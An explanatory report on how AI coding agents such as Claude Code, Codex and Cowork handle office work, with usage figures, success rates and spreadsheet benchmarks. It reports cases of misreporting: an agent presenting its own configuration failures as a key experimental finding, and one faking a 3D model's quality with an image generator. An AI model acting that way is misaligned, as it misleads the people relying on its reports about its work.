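# Using AI coding agents as personal assistants: what they reliably do, where they err, and how people supervise them

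## How does a coding agent do office work?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, writing and running code, and checking the result before its next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Both companies built them for programmers, but much of office work also consists of handling files. People now ask these agents to merge spreadsheets, turn a folder of receipts into an expense report, draft slides from meeting notes, or send a summary every Monday. In 2026 both companies released versions for office work that require no programming knowledge.

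A coding agent edits a spreadsheet by writing code that creates or changes the file's cells and formulas directly, as Wittmann explains in *Claude Code for Non-Coders* (2026). A person would open Excel, click through menus and type into cells. Wittmann's setup uses the Python library openpyxl to read and write Excel workbooks, poppler to extract text from PDFs, and LibreOffice, a free office suite that can run without opening a window, to recalculate formulas. Claude has also been able to point and click on a user's screen since March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), so Wittmann's claim that AI cannot click buttons is too strong. CIO Dive reports that before clicking, Claude looks for a connector, a link that lets it read from or act in another service, such as Gmail or Slack.

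### Between the request and the reply

The model receives the user's request along with a list of tools. It can reply to the user in text or call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. A language model only produces text, so separate software called the harness carries out the call and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step. The harness also gives the model its tools, files, memory and permissions.

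Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers, calls each such pass a turn and describes a small programming job that takes four. In the first turn, the model runs a program's tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads two files. In the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix. Listing the files in a folder takes two or three turns, while a big job can chain dozens of tool calls.

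The loop stops when the model replies without calling a tool, whether or not the work is right. A developer can also cap the number of turns or the spending. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists verification as the last of three phases, after gathering context and acting. The model can often verify code by running tests that programmers have written, but a budget or a client letter usually comes with no equivalent check.

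*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the model and the harness together as the agent. It writes the assessment of the agent's work as S = V(T, E₀, τ, E, O), where T is the task, E₀ is the files and applications at the start, τ is the record of what the agent did, E is the files and applications afterwards, and O is the outcome. Someone who opens only the finished workbook is judging the work from the task and the outcome.

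The harness also determines what the model can see. Throughout a session, from the first request to the last reply, the conversation, file contents and command output must all fit in the model's context window. When the window fills up, the harness replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation can get lost. Standing rules therefore belong in a separate instruction file, which the harness reloads. A new session starts without the old conversation, though the agent may keep some notes from earlier sessions. The harness also enforces the permission mode, which determines which actions the agent may take without asking. In plan mode, for example, the agent proposes its steps for approval before it changes anything.

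Code usually runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the agent's commands can reach only what the user has shared with it. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's version of Claude Code for office work, the sandbox sits on the company's servers, and the agent can read and write only in folders that the user has connected. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* states that isolation protects the computer but does not change what Claude can do through the access it has. The sandbox therefore does not protect files inside a connected folder, but Cowork asks the user before permanently deleting anything there. The same page describes scheduled tasks, in which the harness starts the loop at set times. These run in the cloud even when all the user's devices are off, so nobody may be watching when one goes wrong.

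In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) describes giving Cowork a small job on the day it came out. He asked it to look at blog drafts started within the last three months, leave out any already on the blog, and suggest the ones closest to ready. Cowork, running Claude Opus 4.5, used a single command to list the text files in the drafts folder and found 46. It then ran 44 searches of the site and suggested three drafts. Willison called the response good, but one of the three was an upgrade guide that had already appeared elsewhere and that he had never intended for the blog. The command also selected files *modified* in the past 90 days, although the request was for drafts *started* in the last three months. It would therefore have included an old draft with one recent correction, and nothing in the output would have shown the error.

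### Twelve files into one

*Kill a recurring data chore*, a tutorial by the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), gives a fuller example. It supplies twelve monthly CSV files (plain-text tables with commas between the values) of trips on Divvy, Chicago's bike-share system. Divvy changed its column names and categories in January 2020, so the earlier files do not match the later ones. Someone combining them by hand would have to rename columns and recode categories, and might not treat every month the same way.

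The tutorial's request is long, and most of it settles questions that someone would otherwise have to guess at:

- The merged table uses the new column names. Columns that exist only in the old format, such as trip duration and gender, go; columns that exist only in the new format stay blank for the older trips.
- Exact duplicate rows go, but a row with no station name stays.
- Each row gets an extra column with the month of the file it came from.
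- The agent saves its method as a script, merge_months.py, that the user can run again.

Claude Code opens the files, finds where the format changes, matches the old columns to the new ones, then writes and runs the script. It produces a table of about 30,000 rows, a count of rows for each month, and a list of the busiest stations.

The trip count for April 2020 looks far too low, either because the city's cyclists stayed at home or because the script lost some of their trips. To check, the tutorial has the user ask for the row count of the original April file, before any merging. The dip is real, because Chicago had shut down. This check is more useful than asking "are you sure?" because the count comes directly from the source file, not from the script that may be wrong.

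When October's file arrives, the user drops it into the folder and asks the agent to rerun the script, which takes seconds. Anyone with Python and its pandas library can also run it without the agent. If Divvy renamed its columns again, the script would need a new mapping. Ideally, it would stop with an error, but a carelessly written one might continue and fill the new month with blanks.

### What the script settles and what it leaves open

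The script puts every row through the same steps. If the model instead read the files and typed out the merged table itself, it could write a date differently or skip a line at any of the 30,000 rows. *ProgramTab* (2026) argues that, for cleaning tables in general, code is more efficient than having the model write out the whole table as text and makes inconsistent treatment within a column less likely. A colleague who reads code can also see which columns the script dropped, and reusing it next month will apply the same rules to the new figures.

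An agent's code can run without errors even when the rules in it are wrong. *Fail Loudly* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, describes an operation that runs normally and produces a tidy table of 25 rows, but matches the wrong rows to each other. This is a silent error, a mistake that produces no warning and leaves the result looking finished. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) also lists a query that groups by the wrong column, one that omits a required filter, and a report of total revenue when the decision depended on revenue per customer. A crash is easier to deal with because the agent sees the error message and usually gets another try.

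Some of these mistakes are coding errors, and simple arithmetic exposes many of them. For example, a faulty join can multiply the rows of a table while the column names stay plausible, and *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) points out that a rule on the row count catches this immediately. Other mistakes come from ambiguity in the request. Code can correctly calculate either total revenue or revenue per customer, but inspecting it won't show which one the manager wanted. *PBE Meets LLM* (2025) gave language models example tables from before and after a change and had them write a program to make that change. When the examples were ambiguous, the programs were often wrong, even in cases that a human engineer might have understood. Those models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may well guess better, though they would still have to guess.

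Choosing which files to use raises the same difficulty. Suppose the bike-share folder also held a corrected version of April's data. A script that reads every file in the folder would remove the rows that are identical in both versions, as instructed, but keep both versions of each corrected row, making the April count slightly too high. Only a person who knows that the corrected file replaces the original can say which one to use.

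### A script or a judgment on every row

An agent can rename a column with a rule, but judging whether a customer's complaint sounds angry requires reading it. For that, the agent can call a language model on each row or on a batch of rows. Rules and model calls differ greatly in cost and go wrong in different ways.

*TabClean* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between two ways of using models to repair faulty tables. In the paper's own system, models write a cleaning program from a small sample that a person has corrected by hand, and the program then runs over the whole table without calling a model again. In the other system, IterClean, a model inspects and repairs the values itself. The score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where recall R is the share of wrong cells repaired and precision P falls when a system alters cells that were already right.

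On a tax table of 200,000 rows, the program scored 0.99 and cost $0.08. IterClean, whose evaluation was scaled from a sample, scored 0.02 and cost $93.49. It altered far more correct cells than it repaired wrong ones. The cost gap follows from the method, since a model that reads the whole table costs more with every row. The quality gap is harder to interpret because IterClean ran on GPT-5 mini, while GPT-5.2 planned the program and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote it. The program was also built using 150 corrected rows, while IterClean had five.

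On a hospital table of 1,000 rows the order reversed, with the program scoring 0.87 and IterClean 0.95. The program did almost no damage but repaired only 77% of the wrong cells, while IterClean repaired 91%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to identifiers and address-like fields, where there is too little evidence in the table for a general rule.

A wrong rule in a script affects every row it applies to, each time the script runs, but one example reveals the fault and one correction fixes all the rows. A model's misjudgments, by contrast, are scattered, so finding one does little to locate the others, and a second run may move them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had models judge the same items repeatedly. GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate, a measure of how often repeats change the verdict, was 13.9% at the ordinary randomness setting and 7.9% at zero. The models were small and old, so the figures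 should not be applied to current ones, but the experiment shows that turning the randomness down does not guarantee the same answer twice.

Many office jobs need both methods. *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an analyst with a table of billing complaints. The analyst wants to sort the complaints by the customer's frustration and find out whether frustration and the theme of the complaint explain how long each case took to resolve. In the paper's solution, a model scores each complaint for frustration from 1 to 10 and the scores are saved as a column. Code then uses that column for both the sorting and the statistics. If the model scored the complaints separately for each task, the two sets of scores might disagree, which would make the report inconsistent. A person can also spot-check the saved scores.

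Agents do not reliably divide the work this way on their own. *AvalancheBench* (2026) tested four pairings of model and harness on company data, with harnesses that included Claude Code and Codex. It found that failures seldom came from how the model read text. More often, the agent had set up the reading badly or avoided it, for instance in a way that missed whole groups of subjects. In the complaints example, the equivalent would be a script that searches for the word "angry". It would treat every row alike, but it would miss a customer who writes that this is their fourth letter.

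### From programmers' tool to personal assistant

Anthropic says it built Cowork after people had repurposed Claude Code for nontechnical jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks*. Cowork came out on 12 January 2026 as a preview for Mac users on the most expensive individual plans. Willison judged it to be ordinary Claude Code in a less intimidating window, with the sandbox already set up, and expected OpenAI and Google to follow. Anthropic added scheduled tasks in February and made Cowork generally available in April. In July it moved Cowork from the user's own computer to the cloud, so Cowork can keep working after the laptop closes. Since 16 September, Anthropic has been building it into every Claude conversation, so Cowork is no longer a separate mode for a growing number of subscribers.

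OpenAI's first step came in the spring, when *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* announced agents that run on Codex and can be shared by a team. ChatGPT Work followed on 9 July 2026, and The Standard's *OpenAI unveils long awaited super app as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies* called it a direct answer to Cowork. ChatGPT Work uses Codex technology to produce spreadsheets, slides and documents from a person's files and connected apps, and like Cowork it can run on a schedule. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) keeps Codex as a separate coding agent within the same desktop app, though more than a million people were already using Codex for work other than software.

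The assistants released in the autumn can start the loop themselves. Meta's Muse appeared on 8 September, OpenAI's Dots on 29 September and Anthropic's Claude Duet on 21 October, and all three keep working while their users are away. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) reports that Duet checks a person's connected accounts every few hours without a prompt, and may find an unpaid invoice and draft the reminder. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), it checks with the user before acting on their behalf. Duet is still a preview. In late November, *Anthropic Brings Its Always-On AI Agent Claude Duet to India* (Faisal, 2026) reported its extension from the United States to India, Indonesia, Brazil and Japan, with a public beta for teams and a private one for large companies.

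## What do people delegate, and how often does it succeed?

People mostly give Claude Cowork the routine work that surrounds a job, such as combining scattered updates into one report, reconciling spreadsheets or building a checklist for new hires. *How people are using Claude Cowork* (Anthropic, 2026) sorted 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organizations between 11 and 31 May 2026 into 20 categories of work.

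| Category of work | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Business process and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| DevOps and infrastructure (running software and servers) | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis and business intelligence | 5.8% |
| Document processing and extraction | 4.1% |
| Sales and revenue operations | 4.0% |
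| Personal assistance | 3.8% |
| The other eleven categories | about 10% |

Anthropic calls the two largest categories "the work around the work". It suggests that a lawyer might leave formatting and filing to Cowork and spend more time on difficult cases. The shares are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because they measure only the kind of work in each session, not what people did with the time they saved.

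The largest category, business operations (33.4%), is partly a catch-all. Anthropic's list has no separate heading for finance, human resources or marketing, so this category includes both an accountant's month-end reconciliation and an office manager's onboarding checklist. An error in the reconciliation would usually be more serious, but the 33.4% figure doesn't show how often people delegate that kind of job.

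Anthropic did not measure whether any of these sessions succeeded, which is the most important limitation for anyone deciding what to delegate. An automated system assigned the labels, and no person read the sessions. Anthropic used only the weeks after a shift in the shares around 11 May, because the shift looked like a change in its labelling. It also capped the number of sessions it collected per hour, so the data underrepresent busy hours and cannot show total Cowork use. Each session counts equally, whether it was a two-minute status update or an afternoon of research.

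### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's figures suggest that people delegate similar work to Codex. *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026. About 20% were knowledge workers, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. They mainly used Codex to make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. Data analysis and research were among their fastest-growing uses.

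People are also delegating bigger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly tenfold growth in the first half of 2026 in the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week, and 26.6% used skills, which are saved instructions for complex workflows.

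None of these figures measures how often the work was correct. Johnston and colleagues also found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much output in June 2026 as in November 2025, counted in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. This increase does not necessarily mean that lawyers did more legal work, and they may only have more text to read. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, cautions that every metric in the study comes from OpenAI. Anthropic also sells the product whose use it measures.

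*ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) introduces a broader public dataset from OpenAI that covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. But the dataset describes consumers using ChatGPT, so it is a weak guide to what people delegate to an agent that can change their files.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic has studied Claude Code in more depth than Cowork. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Most of the work was programming. Overall, only 13% of sessions produced data analysis or prose, though that share rose from about 10% to 20% over the period. The study excludes jobs that ran without a person in the conversation, such as scheduled reports.

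A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

In the bike-share example, the user's instruction to keep rows with no station name would be a planning decision. How the script finds duplicate rows would be an execution decision, which few users would want to make. Claude makes the other 30% of planning decisions, such as whether to report total revenue or revenue per customer. These deserve more attention because they determine what the work should be.

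In a typical session, the user sent about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions in response to each. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. People who leave the planning to Claude therefore have fewer chances to notice that it has misunderstood them.

### How a model judged success

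Anthropic could not ask users whether they got what they wanted, so it had a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge each session from its transcript. The judgment took three steps:

1. One classifier decided whether the person had succeeded, partially succeeded or failed, or had no clear goal. Anthropic then set aside the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal.
2. Another looked for evidence of success, such as passing tests, a commit (a saved change in a project's version history) or the user explicitly confirming that the work was right.
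3. Another looked for evidence of trouble, such as errors, repeated attempts or complaints from the user.

A session counted as a *verified success* if the model judged it successful and found at least one piece of hard evidence for this. By this measure, users the model rated as novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, and those it rated intermediate or higher succeeded in 28–33%. Novices achieved at least partial success in 77% of sessions, and the others did in 91–92%.

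Many sessions may succeed without being verified, so a low verified success rate doesn't imply a high failure rate. If someone asks for a letter to a supplier, pastes it into an email and closes the window, there are no tests to pass and nothing to commit. However good the letter was, the session can't count as verified unless the user types something like "that's perfect". Office work seldom leaves hard evidence such as passing tests or commits. Differences between occupations may also partly reflect how often users confirm success. Managers had the highest verified success of any large group in sessions that produced code, but Anthropic notes that they may just be more likely to say when they get what they asked for.

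About 23% of novices' sessions did not even partially succeed, compared with 8–9% for users rated intermediate or higher. These figures are closer to a failure rate, but they are probably too low for someone who needs finished work, because a budget that is right except for one department could well count as a partial success. A silent error might not lower the score at all. If neither Claude nor the user noticed that a filter was missing, the transcript would look successful.

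The sessions are also old by now. Success rates rose over the seven months of the study, and newer models may well do better.

### Why knowing the subject helps

"Expertise" in Anthropic's study means knowledge of the task, which a person can have without being able to program. The study counts as an expert an accountant who has never used Python but can spell out the reconciliation rules a script has to follow, and who notices the unusual case it gets wrong at month-end. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust, a programming language they don't know, counts as a beginner.

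The model rated each user on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the reverse. Anthropic then compared sessions from the same month with the same kind of work and subject, tasks of similar value, and users from the same broad occupational group. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so users got most of the benefit from a working knowledge of the subject.

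When sessions hit trouble, novices still reached at least partial success in 60% of them, compared with 80–81% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5–7%. Experts recovered more often even though their troubled sessions involved tasks worth about twice as much, which suggests that their problems were harder.

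A programming background mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%, respectively.

Some of the link between expertise and success may come from how Anthropic measured them, because a model rated both from the same transcript. When a session goes smoothly, Claude has little reason to correct the user, which could make the user look more knowledgeable. Comparing similar tasks does not remove this problem. An experiment that gave the same task to people with different levels of knowledge about the subject would be better evidence.

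Still, there is reason to expect a real effect. The accountant knows what a correct reconciliation looks like, so they can ask for one and recognize when it is missing. People who use an agent outside their own field lose that advantage. Such use appears to be common. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes people using AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, some of which become a regular part of their work. A marketing manager who drafts contracts this way may get a document that looks finished and have no good way to tell whether it is sound.

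### When the agent works alone

The people in Anthropic's study could correct Claude as it worked. In tests of professional work, the agent usually gets a brief and some files, and its finished work is then graded. Success rates in these tests are much lower.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and interactive data tools. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

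In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the items on a rubric of what Epoch would expect from an employee's work. Even so, according to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision. They add that such work can still be useful, but a person has to find and fix each mistake.

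One of those mistakes shows why people need to know the subject to find them. GPT-6 Astra, assigned to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models, set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader unfamiliar with such experiments might have accepted the conclusion.

The newest models have not changed the overall result. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard for employees.

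Epoch's test is small and reflects one organization's standards. It also leaves out some work that agents already do well. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The agents did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgment or pick up a style from examples. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it included too much information, while Epoch's designer produced a simple chart.

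The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 freelance projects in 23 fields and a median of 11.5 hours of human work per project, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Agents get no partial credit for a nearly finished project. A project counts as a success only if human evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the paid professional's and good enough for a client to accept.

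In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5 on a test of digital labor automation. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. Some early reports listed Fable 5 at 16.1% because US export controls had interrupted its evaluation after 218 projects. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since then, so the best agents can probably score above 15.8% now.

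The Center for AI Safety got these results from coding agents, running the Anthropic models in Claude Code and the OpenAI models in Codex, with an added tool that let them click and type in ordinary applications. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project. A separate critic agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget of $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5) ran out. Few people would give an agent this much time and money for a small task such as tidying a spreadsheet.

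Much of the Remote Labor Index is design, architecture, video and audio work that few office workers need, such as animated advertisements and 3D models of engagement rings. An agent that fails at these jobs might still handle a folder of receipts. The results suggest that the length of a job is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it, since agents did not succeed less often on jobs that take a human professional longer. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours, but could not do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music.

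### Who does the grading

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge opened the finished work in real applications and decided whether a client would accept it. Its developers tuned it so that its success rate matched the human one for four earlier systems, but it was far too generous to newer models:

| Model | Success rate, human evaluators | Success rate, AI judge |
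|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and render a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to discover this.

This is a reason to be cautious about the 91–92% in Anthropic's study, which also depends on a model's judgment. The size of the error may be quite different there, because Anthropic's classifier worked from transcripts and its task was easier. But transcripts show the finished work even less directly than the evidence given to the AI judge.

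In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts from each industry compare the AI's work with a professional's. OpenAI also built an automated grader for the test, but the Center for AI Safety notes that it agrees with the experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other. Work that matches or beats a professional's may still not be ready to send, since a client might want changes to both versions.

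The choice of tasks matters as much as the grading. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that GDPval should not choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in the fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, quantitative trading and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November. That ranking may help a trading firm choose a model, but is less relevant to someone who wants help with onboarding checklists.

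Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also found that every model scored below 25% on real-world job tasks, The College Fix reported. Sun, a researcher the outlet interviewed, still expects jobs made up of routine, well-defined procedures to be disrupted first, because repetitive work produces data that is easier to collect, check and train on. Much of the work people give Cowork is routine in this way, including status reports and spreadsheet reconciliations. Broad tests of professional work are weak evidence of how accurately agents do these tasks.

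## How accurate are the spreadsheets?

In tests on business spreadsheets, agents get most cells right but leave at least one mistake in most workbooks. Cell accuracy is the share of required cells that are right, and workbook accuracy is the share of workbooks with no wrong cell. Someone sending a budget to a client needs the whole workbook to be right, because the wrong cell may be the total.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests agents on 321 business tasks. Finance professionals took finished workbooks, removed or damaged parts of them, and wrote instructions for restoring them. On average, a workbook has 11.8 sheets and the agent has to change 593.5 cells. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the eight models in the main comparison, getting an average of 77.2% of the required cells right but only 34.89% of the tasks.

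| Kind of task | Tasks | Average sheets | Average cells to change | Cell accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 | Tasks fully right, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97 | 1.2 | 65.7 | 91.97% | 52.58% |
| Financial modeling | 100 | 15.3 | 1,164.5 | 89.69% | 34.00% |
| Debugging | 100 | 21.1 | 656.6 | 50.38% | 12.00% |
| Visualization | 24 | 1.7 | 88.3 | no cell score | 62.50% |
| All | 321 | 11.8 | 593.5 | 77.20% | 34.89% |

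In a template task, the agent fills in a small sheet. Financial modeling tasks are much larger, such as completing a company's tax, profit and cash flow forecasts across linked sheets. In a debugging task, the agent must find errors that the professionals planted, with no hint of where they are. In a visualization task, the agent makes a chart, which counts as correct if it meets more than 70% of the items on its checklist, according to the benchmark's website. Excluding chart tasks, Opus 4.6 got 97 of 297 workbooks fully right, or about 33%.

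To pass any of the other tasks, an agent has to match the reference workbook in every cell, including the cells it should have left alone. An agent that completes every forecast correctly but overwrites one old figure fails.

Debugging is especially hard under this rule, because the agent has to repair every planted error and change nothing else. Opus 4.6 restored 86.6% of the affected cells where the professionals had reversed a plus or minus sign, but only 18.4% where formulas displayed an error code such as #REF!. Error codes are easy to see, but one broken reference on another sheet can cause many of them, so the agent has to trace them to their source and work out what the reference should have been.

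### Why the errors cluster

A template task requires about 66 cells on average. If each cell had an independent 91.97% chance of being right, a workbook of that size would have about a 0.4% chance of being perfect (0.9197⁶⁶), but 52.58% of the workbooks were perfect. Variation in template size is unlikely to explain the gap, because with independent errors even an eight-cell template would be perfect only about half the time.

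Opus 4.6 made no mistakes in 51 of the 97 templates. In the other 46, it got about 83% of the cells right on average, or around 11 wrong cells in a typical template.

Spreadsheet errors are likely to cluster because formulas depend on one another. A wrong growth rate for 2026 makes the revenue forecast wrong for every later year, along with the profit, tax and cash figures calculated from it. Agents also write formulas with a script, which usually repeats a wrong reference in every column.

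Cell accuracy is a poor guide to how much repair a workbook needs, because 11 wrong cells could be 11 separate mistakes, or one wrong assumption and 10 cells that depend on it.

### Too little inspection and the wrong cells

*SpreadsheetBench 2* defines six kinds of failure, based on a manual review of a sample of Opus 4.6's failed attempts, and uses Claude Code to sort the failures into them. The two most common were *insufficient inspection*, in which the agent doesn't look at enough of the workbook before editing it, and *wrong target selection*, in which it makes the right kind of edit in the wrong cells or sheets.

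One failure involved both. The agent had to fill six groups of empty cells in a model of a bank, and it wrote the formulas from its general knowledge of finance. For book value per share, for example, it used the textbook formula, total equity divided by the number of shares. But the agent's formulas pointed to rows that did not match this model's layout, and only 3 of 73 cells were right. The agent also broke working calculations by filling cells that had to stay empty for other formulas to work.

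In a financial model of Procter & Gamble, the agent had to calculate the debt-to-equity ratio. The row below held a similar ratio that counted both short-term and long-term borrowing as debt, so the agent copied that definition. The reference answer counts only long-term borrowing, so in one cell the agent's ratio was 0.46 instead of 0.23. Analysts use both definitions, and the agent's figure might be acceptable in another workbook. Its mistake was not checking how the rest of this workbook defined debt.

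Spending longer on inspection does not always help. In a 13-sheet model of the car repair chain Monro, the agent inspected the workbook for 17 steps and found all three double counts. It fixed two but left the third, a clear error, because it had grouped it with patterns that might have been intentional. Across all debugging tasks, Opus 4.6 spent more than 60% of its steps on inspection but got only 12% of the workbooks fully right.

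Part of the difficulty comes from how people lay out their data. Excel can register a block of cells as a table with named columns, but many people just type headings and figures into a sheet. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on both layouts. The models correctly answered 78–86% of the questions about registered tables, but only 48–58% of those about ordinary ranges that looked like tables. These results suggest that agents can misread a sheet that looks clear to its owner. They do not prove that registering a table would improve an agent's work, because the two sets of questions were different.

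Agents also miss information when they read a spreadsheet's displayed values but ignore its formulas. *Finch* (2025), a test built largely on real files from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, gives an example from a pricing sheet. One column's heading suggests a daily measure of exposure, but its formula shows that it reflects a 55-day payment period. An agent that relies on the heading will misuse the column in every later calculation.

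### Building a workbook from scratch

Most tasks in SpreadsheetBench 2 require the agent to finish or repair someone else's workbook. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) had agents build complete workbooks and included newer models. Claude Fable 5 ran in Claude Cowork and Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex and ChatGPT Work.

The tasks come from two international competitions in financial modeling and a training course for finance professionals. In one task, the agent reads a PDF about the purchase of a fictional company called Macrohard. It must then build linked forecasts of the company's profit, assets and cash, and calculate the investor's rate of return over ten years.

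A judge model compares the finished workbook with a reference solution and passes or fails it on a list of criteria. These fall into three groups:

- **Accuracy** covers whether the agent did everything the task required and got the right figures.
- **Formula** covers whether a colleague could follow the calculations, and whether they would still work after a change to the inputs.
- **Format** covers how readable the workbook is, including its layout, labels and number formats.

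Each criterion has a weight, and the weighted results add up to a score out of 100. Yen and colleagues acknowledge that any choice of weights is subjective. In their comparison, human experts agreed with the judge on 92% of 408 ratings. A workbook could lose the same number of points for a wrong answer or for several presentation faults. A score of 80 does not mean that 80% of the cells are right, or that 80% of the workbooks are ready to use.

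On easy tasks, which require little knowledge of finance, Claude Code had the highest score, at 92.4. An example is a calculation for a first-time home buyer. On medium-hard tasks, which a recent graduate could not do without help from an experienced modeler, Codex had the highest score, at 72.6. Claude Code's score therefore fell by at least 19.8 points between the two levels. Most agents spent longer on the harder tasks but still scored lower.

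Claude Cowork was the strongest agent overall, but Yen and colleagues still judge it to be far from reliably meeting professional standards. The results on easy tasks may be more relevant to office workers who need an expense report or a simple budget. But the difficulty ratings reflect both how complex the calculations are and how much finance they involve, so a budget with many linked sheets could still be hard.

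### The same model in different software

The harness made a large difference to these scores. Yen and colleagues tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in its own company's product and in a simple harness the researchers wrote. Each model did substantially better in its company's product. In the simple harness, the leading models all scored about the same.

The simple harness had obvious handicaps. It gave the model 19 fixed tools, and the one for writing formulas filled a single cell at a time. On one complex task, Opus 4.6 needed 3,138 tool calls. Claude Code and Codex, by contrast, can fill thousands of cells with one script. The simple harness also allowed at most 15 rounds with the model and kept only the last three in its history. Yen and colleagues could not see in detail how the commercial harnesses work, so they could not establish which differences mattered most.

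A smaller experiment in *SpreadsheetBench 2* shows that a commercial harness is not always better. It ran one model, GLM-5, in four harnesses on 50 tasks. The benchmark's own harness, which let the model write and run code for up to 50 turns, got 15.45% of the tasks right, compared with 14.20% for Claude Code and 8.66% each for two other coding agents, Cline and Kilo Code. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is only three or four workbooks.

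Putting the agent inside Excel does not guarantee better spreadsheets either. Yen and colleagues inspected the finished workbooks and found that Claude's Excel add-in did worse than the ordinary Claude website, which was running Opus 4.6. The add-in used inconsistent font colors, left out units and typed in results that formulas should have calculated.

### Right numbers in a faulty workbook

A hard-coded value is a number typed into a cell where a formula should calculate it. Agents that work in code can easily produce hard-coded values, since they can calculate a forecast in Python and write only the results into the workbook. Claude did this on one MBABench task, a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows. The numbers were correct, but no formula connected them to the inputs, so a manager could not trace how Claude had reached them, and changing an assumption would not change the results.

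Formulas can also contain hard-coded values. To estimate overhead costs, Claude's Excel add-in multiplied revenue by 0.26, when it should have referred to the cell containing that assumption. If the user later changes the assumption to 0.30, any formulas that refer to the cell will update, but overhead costs will stay at 26% of revenue. This may be harder to notice than if nothing in the sheet updated.

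Yen and colleagues found that the Excel add-ins and ChatGPT Pro were particularly prone to hard-coding numbers instead of writing formulas. The numbers were usually right, which suggests that the agents could do the calculations but didn't build them into the spreadsheet. This may not matter for a one-off figure in an email, but in a budget that someone will update every month, hard-coded results won't change when the inputs do.

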